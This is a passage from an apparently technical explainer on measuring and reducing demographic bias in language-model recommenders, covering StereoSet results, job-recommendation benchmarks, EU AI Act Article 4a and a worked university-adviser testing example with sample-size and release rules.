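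Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, found more frequent harm. They tried four fixes on ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, each time targeting gender, race, religion or profession. The test, StereoSet, gives the model a sentence followed by a stereotyped continuation, an anti-stereotyped one and an irrelevant one. The overall score is

$$\text{ICAT} = \text{LMS} \times \frac{\min(\text{SS},\, 100 - \text{SS})}{50}$$

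LMS is the percentage of cases in which the model ranks a relevant continuation above the irrelevant one. SS is the percentage in which it ranks the stereotype above its opposite, so 50 is ideal.

The ICAT score improved significantly on the targeted attribute in 20.6% of the 160 experiments and worsened significantly in 31.5% of the tests on other attributes. However, ICAT can fall even when a model becomes less stereotyped, because it also depends on language ability. If a fix moves the stereotype score (SS) from 60 to 55 but lowers the language modeling score (LMS) from 90 to 78, ICAT falls from 72 to 70.2. Some of what Chand and colleagues count as spillover may therefore be general damage to the model's language ability.

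The fixes were also unreliable on their own targets:

| Fix | Experiments in which the stereotype score fell on the target |
|---|---|
| Editing the parameters (BiasEdit) | 72.5% |
| Anti-bias instruction | 45.0% |
| Projection in the last five layers | 42.5% |
| Projection in one layer | 35.0% |

BiasEdit trained on StereoSet examples, which probably gave it an advantage. The results for religion are the least certain because StereoSet had only 78 usable examples on religion, so a single changed answer moves SS by 1.3 points. Chand and colleagues acknowledge criticism that some StereoSet items don't reflect harmful stereotypes.

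Neither study tested recommendations. A fix for gender might change how strongly the model responds to class and nationality in requests like those in the university audit. A developer could check by measuring the gender, class and nationality gaps before and after applying the fix.

### Testing on job recommendations

Recommending jobs is a harder test than recommending films, because people may want jobs they don't qualify for, or qualify for jobs they have never considered. Ma and colleagues point to two benchmarks, FairWork and JobRec, as more realistic settings, but neither provides much evidence about fixes.

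FairWork (Hu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) is a framework for measuring bias in job recommenders with data from the job site CareerBuilder. Its measures include statistical parity (equal rates of recommendation), equal opportunity (equal rates among people for whom the job is suitable) and differences in precision (how often a recommendation is suitable).

A system may satisfy one of these measures and fail the others. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women qualify for an engineering job, and in each group a system recommends it to 80% of those who qualify and 10% of the rest. The system satisfies equal opportunity, but it recommends the job to 45 men and 24 women, and 89% of those men and 67% of those women qualify. A fix could therefore look good in one study and bad in another that uses a different measure.

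*De-conflating Preference and Qualification* (2026) introduced JobRec, which learns separately what applicants want and what they qualify for. A model trained only on preferences treats most failed matches as lack of interest, so it learns little about eligibility. When trained on both preferences and qualifications, JobRec reached a top-five recall of 76.7% for jobs that applicants qualified for. This could help a qualified woman whose past choices include few engineering jobs, but Ma and colleagues list only recall and NDCG as measures for JobRec, and neither compares women with men.

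*Foundation Models at Work* (2025) tries to reduce bias by rewriting the job advert. A language model writes a new version while a second component adjusts its token probabilities to make the wording less biased. A simulated matching engine then removes candidates who don't meet the essential requirements, ranks the rest by how similar their profiles are to the advert and scores the diversity of those at the top. This test can show whether new wording changes an algorithm's ranking, but not whether more women would apply.

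Rotar and colleagues tested fairness instructions on records from a real job site, and the instructions' effect depended on the attribute even within that one data set.

### Mostly films and small models

The evidence on fairness in language-model recommenders relies heavily on film data. Ma and colleagues list the data used in about 43 studies. Eighteen used some version of MovieLens, and 12 of those used MovieLens 1M, which has ratings from 6,040 people. Three studies used CareerBuilder, two used insurance data and one, the university audit, used university profiles. Because the 12 MovieLens 1M studies draw on the same people, they aren't independent tests of whether a fix works for other users.

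Most fixes that change or train a model have also been tested only on small models from 2023 and 2024. UFO used Llama 2 7B, and FUDLR used Llama 3.1 8B. The three models in the study of gender training had 7 or 8 billion parameters and came out between December 2023 and September 2024. Karvonen and Marks edited models with up to 27 billion parameters, but could test only prompts on commercial models.

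Larger models may cope better with some fixes. Chand and colleagues found that smaller models generally lost more of their language ability after debiasing. In *Fair on the Surface?*, changing only the user's identity had less internal effect on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model than on a 7-billion-parameter one. The larger model matched users' favourite genres about as well as the smaller one. But anti-bias instructions also failed on large commercial models when the hiring prompts were realistic.

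Several tests on models released in 2026 used fixes that don't require access to the models' parameters. Re-ranking made recommendations from GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro less typical of the user's demographic group, and web search helped GPT-5.6 Terra name real local providers.

The test of prestige in paper recommendations compares old and new models more directly, though it didn't concern demographic bias. The milder instruction to ignore prestige helped slightly on average but made the problem worse in the three most advanced models. A developer who chose it because it worked on an older model could make a newer one worse.

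## Choosing, combining and checking the remedies

A developer should find out why an option is missing before choosing a remedy. The model may lack any information about a university, or have the information but fail to produce the name. It may also rank the university too low for every student, or recommend it only to some groups. The developer can usually tell these cases apart by asking the model a few hundred questions.

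### Finding the cause

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, 2026) devised a test that separates missing knowledge from failed recall. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and asked 13 models about each one in several ways, eight times per question. A direct question might ask where a band played its first concert, and the reverse question would ask which band played its first concert at that club. In another version, the question followed the original passage, cut off just before the answer. If a model was usually right with the passage, the researchers counted the fact as stored. They counted it as known only if, without the passage, the model was also usually right on two wordings of the direct question and two of the reverse one.

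GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first. With reasoning, models recalled 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. The best models stored obscure facts almost as often as popular ones, but recalled them much less often. Models also did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, but not when the questions were multiple choice.

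A request for recommendations resembles a reverse question, because the student describes a course and the model has to generate the name of a university that offers it. When asked about Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology, a model might correctly generate that it is in Kumasi and teaches civil engineering, but leave it out when a student asks for engineering courses in Ghana.

A developer can extend the earlier check on 50 missing universities by adding reverse questions and passages about each one. They also need the counterfactual test to find differences between groups.

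| Result | Likely cause | First remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong even with a passage about the university or multiple-choice answers | Missing knowledge | Catalogue retrieval |
| Right about the university when given its name, but unable to name it from a description | Failed recall | Reasoning before answering, or catalogue retrieval |
| Right in both directions, but absent from everyone's lists | Low ranking | Re-ranking, or a fairness term for items |
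| In some groups' lists but not others' | Different treatment of users | Removing irrelevant demographic details, then an instruction or a fairness term for users |

Calderon and colleagues found that larger models mainly had fewer gaps in what they stored, so missing knowledge is more likely in small models like those in the university audit. It is also more likely for universities with little or no Wikipedia coverage. Even a model that passes the test should get fees and deadlines from a catalogue, since these change every year.

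### Choosing by access

A developer who can change only the prompt can start by deleting demographic details that don't affect which options suit the user. In Li and colleagues' film tests, stating gender did not clearly improve accuracy. The developer can then ask for relevant facts, such as a budget, and compare two or three fairness instructions. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, is not a useful substitute, because Espín-Noboa and Méndez found that it made lists of physicists less consistent but hardly changed their diversity or parity.

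A developer who controls retrieval can add missing options and correct outdated facts. With access to the model's parameters, a developer can change how the model ranks options it already has information about. If a provider accepts training examples but not a custom loss, the developer can still balance the examples.

The table compares the main remedies. The accuracy results come from different data sets and models, so they are examples of what can happen and can't be used to decide which remedy is best.

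| Remedy | Access needed | Group labels needed | Cost | Accuracy in tests | Characteristic failure | Updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness instruction | Prompt | None | Longer prompt | Unchanged to about a quarter lower | Widens some gaps or over-corrects | Edit a sentence |
| Facts about the user | Prompt | None | More questions for the user | Rarely measured | Weak clues, such as wealth, add stereotypes | New facts with each request |
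| Catalogue retrieval | Search and documents | None | Building and maintaining the catalogue | More real options where the model knew few | Catalogue or search omits the same places | Edit an entry |
| Balancing documents or re-ranking lists | Search results or finished list | For options, sometimes for users | Little computing | Slightly higher to less than half the hits | Brings in poor matches | Change a setting |
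| Reweighting | Training data and fine-tuning | For every training example | One fine-tuning run | Unchanged to less than half the hits | Keeps stereotypes in users' own choices | Retrain |
| Fairness penalty or adversarial training | Parameters and loss | For users or items in training | Longer training and tuning | Unchanged to a fifth fewer first-place hits | Improves the penalised measure but not the lists | Retrain for each target |
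| Editing the model's internal vectors | Parameters | For examples that define the direction | Usually less than retraining | Almost unchanged to a third fewer first-place hits | Lists can become less alike | Recompute for each model |

For most services, prompts and retrieval are the better first choice because they are easy to reverse. Adding a fairness term to training is worthwhile if the model already has accurate information about the options but still treats groups differently.

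### The problem of group labels

To reweight examples by gender, a developer has to know the gender of every user in the training data. Adversarial training needs the same labels to train its classifier. But a film site or a student adviser may have no good reason to ask for ethnicity or income, and users who volunteer this information may differ from those who don't.

Instructions and catalogues work without demographic labels, but testing them still requires some. Invented users are the easiest source, because the tester decides each one's gender and nationality. Such tests can show whether a user's stated gender or nationality changes the recommendations, but not whether real women find them less useful than men do.

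Guessing the labels causes other problems. Espín-Noboa and Méndez inferred physicists' gender and ethnicity from their names, using tools with reported F1 scores of 0.95 for gender and 0.84 for ethnicity (F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). The ethnic categories, which were Asian, Black, Hispanic and White, come from the United States and would be of little use for comparing Ghanaian with Nigerian students.

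Wrong labels also hide bias. If a tool mislabels a share $e$ of each of two equally large groups at random, then

$$\text{measured gap} = (1 - 2e) \times \text{true gap}$$

If 10% of labels are wrong at random, a five-point gap looks like four points, and detecting it takes about 56% more answers. In practice, the errors are unlikely to be random, since a name-based tool will probably do worst on names that are rare in its data.

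Inferring demographic labels can also harm users directly. It can record something a person chose not to disclose, or classify a non-binary person as a man or a woman. Leaving the labels out doesn't prevent this, because language models can infer gender and occupation from what users write, as Ma and colleagues note. A survey of volunteers, with the answers kept apart from the chat logs, is a better source of labels for real users.

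### What EU law allows

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 and added Article 4a, which sets out who may use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The Act previously gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems, meaning the organisations that develop them or market them under their own name. Article 4a extends it to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and professional users of other AI systems and models. The permission could therefore cover an AI university adviser whether or not the law classes it as high-risk.

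The permission covers only exceptional cases in which the processing is strictly necessary. Outside the rules for high-risk providers, the suspected bias must also be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. An adviser that steers students away from courses by ethnicity has a stronger case than a film recommender. Six further conditions all apply, and the second column gives their likely consequences for a recommender:

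| Condition | Likely consequence |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective | Use invented profiles first, and real data only for what they can't show |
| Limits on re-use, with up-to-date security and privacy protection | Don't use the labels to personalise recommendations |
| Strict and documented control of access | Only authorised staff see the labels |
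| No transfer to other parties and no access by them | Don't send real users' ethnicity to another company's model |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever is first | Plan later tests around invented profiles or newly collected data |
| Records of why the processing was necessary and other data would not do | Write down the reasons before collecting anything |

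The rules cover only special categories of personal data. The annotated text of *Article 4a* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists these as data about a person's race or ethnicity, political views, religious or philosophical beliefs, union membership, health, sex life or sexual orientation, along with genetic data and biometric data used for identification. Gender, age, nationality and income are not on the list, so ordinary data protection law governs them. But nationality can sometimes reveal ethnic origin, and a record that someone is transgender may reveal health information, so both need legal advice.

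Article 4a does not require the newly included organisations to look for bias, though Article 10 separately requires providers of high-risk systems to do so. The extension is also contested. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities recommended keeping the processing of sensitive data strictly necessary and clearly limited, as the National Law Review reported, and the final text requires strict necessity throughout. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, still concludes in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the amendments weaken or complicate the safeguards on this data.

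### Combining remedies

Developers will often need more than one remedy, since a catalogue can add Ghanaian universities to a model's recommendations without changing which subjects it suggests to women. But one remedy can weaken another, as when web search reduced the gains from asking for diverse lists of physicists.

*Decoupling popularity bias and user fairness in LLM-based recommendation systems*, a master's thesis from Aalto University, tested combinations of prompts on a larger scale. It used 434,880 prompts based on MovieLens 1M and varied how they described the user's taste, whether they gave demographic details, and how they asked for less popular films. Including a mix of films the user liked and disliked raised accuracy by 42%. Asking for films from different periods reduced popularity bias but lowered accuracy by 1%, while strict instructions to exclude popular films lowered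 accuracy by up to 65%.

Removing the popularity bias did not make the lists independent of demographics, since even minimal demographic details halved the overlap between lists. The only combination that met all the thesis's thresholds used the mixed tastes, the request for different periods and no demographic details. Leaving those details out avoids the demographic problem but doesn't help when users mention their gender or nationality themselves.

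Work that combines prompts with a custom training loss has also focused on popularity bias. The university audit suggests combining better context data with a fairness-aware loss, but there is little direct evidence for or against this combination.

A developer can test any pair of remedies with four versions of the system: neither remedy, each one alone, and both. Suppose African universities get 4% of recommendations with neither remedy, 7% with only an instruction, 30% with only a catalogue, and 24% with both. The instruction raises the share by itself but lowers it once the catalogue is in place. A developer who tested only the first and last versions would see a rise from 4% to 24% and could wrongly conclude that the remedies work well together.

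Adding missing options first usually makes sense. The developer should then measure the gaps between users again before training anything, since the new documents may have changed those gaps.

### A university adviser from target to release

Suppose a counselling service rents a commercial language model to advise students applying to master's programmes. The service controls the prompt and the search, but not the model's parameters. The results in this example are invented.

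The service sets two targets before testing. For engineering students who differ only in gender, the share of lists that include a social-policy programme may differ by at most five percentage points. African universities should get at least 80% of their reference share, which the service bases on the programmes in its catalogue that match each student's subject, budget and qualifications, so that it reflects what students could use. This only works if the catalogue covers African universities properly.

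Next, the service works out how many answers it needs. To detect a difference between rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ with 80% power (an 80% chance of finding a real difference) at the usual 5% significance level, the number per group is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

For 30% and 25%, this gives about 1,250 answers per group. Telling 30% from 20% takes about 290 per group, and 30% from 28% about 8,100.

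The formula assumes that answers are independent, but repeated answers to the same request are correlated. With $m$ answers per profile and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the total number of answers must be $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times as large, so new profiles are more useful than repeats. The university audit by Shailya and colleagues used 120 profiles per gender with ten answers each, or 1,200 answers per gender. If the correlation were 0.3, these would be worth only about 320 independent answers, enough to detect a ten-point gap but not a five-point one.

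Pairing requests can reduce the number needed. If each woman's request is matched with one that differs only in gender, and the two answers differ on social policy in 15% of pairs, about 460 pairs are enough to detect a five-point gap.

The service tests 1,250 profiles per gender without pairing them. Social policy appears in 36% of women's lists and 25% of men's. African universities make up 40% of the suitable programmes but only 5% of the recommendations. The service then asks the model about 50 of the missing universities. The model describes 30 correctly when given their names, but can name only eight when given their city and subjects. It lacks knowledge of some universities and fails to recall others it knows, and a catalogue can help with both problems.

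With catalogue retrieval, the African share rises to 34%, or 85% of the reference share, which meets the second target. The gender gap is still seven points (32% and 25%). So the service removes gender from the prompt and uses it only when a student asks for a separate scholarship search.

Repeating the original gender test could not detect bias now, because the woman's and man's prompts would be identical. The service instead tests with first names and membership of women's or men's sports clubs, which real students might mention. The rates are now 26% and 25%.

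### A rule for release

A gap that isn't statistically significant may still be large. With 200 answers per group, the 95% confidence interval for this one-point gap would run from about −7.5 to 9.5 points, which is compatible with both no bias and a gap nearly twice the permitted size.

A better rule is to release the system only if the whole interval lies within the ±5-point limit. With 1,250 answers per group, the interval runs from −2.4 to 4.4, so the adviser passes.

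This rule requires slightly more data than detecting a gap does. If both true rates were 25%, an adviser with no gap would pass about 65% of the time with 1,250 answers per group, and 80% with about 1,580. Applying the rule to many gaps makes it much stricter. With ten independent gaps and an 80% chance of passing each, a fair system would pass them all only 11% of the time. The service should therefore base the release decision on a few chosen gaps and use the rest to find problems that need a closer look.

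The rule should also protect the quality of the recommendations. For example, it could require that at least 98% of the recommended programmes exist and fit the budget, and that neither women nor men get worse subject matches than before. The final test should use profiles that were not used to choose the remedies, and include some longer conversations.

Shailya and colleagues recommend comparing each new model version with fairness baselines before deployment, as part of routine software testing. They propose two scores for this, but those scores have faults, so raw rates and shares are safer. The service should also repeat the test when it changes the prompt, the catalogue or the search settings.

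Espín-Noboa and Méndez advise searching for candidates, matching names to real records and tracking sources in separate steps. If African universities' share later falls to 15%, the service can find the step at which they were lost.
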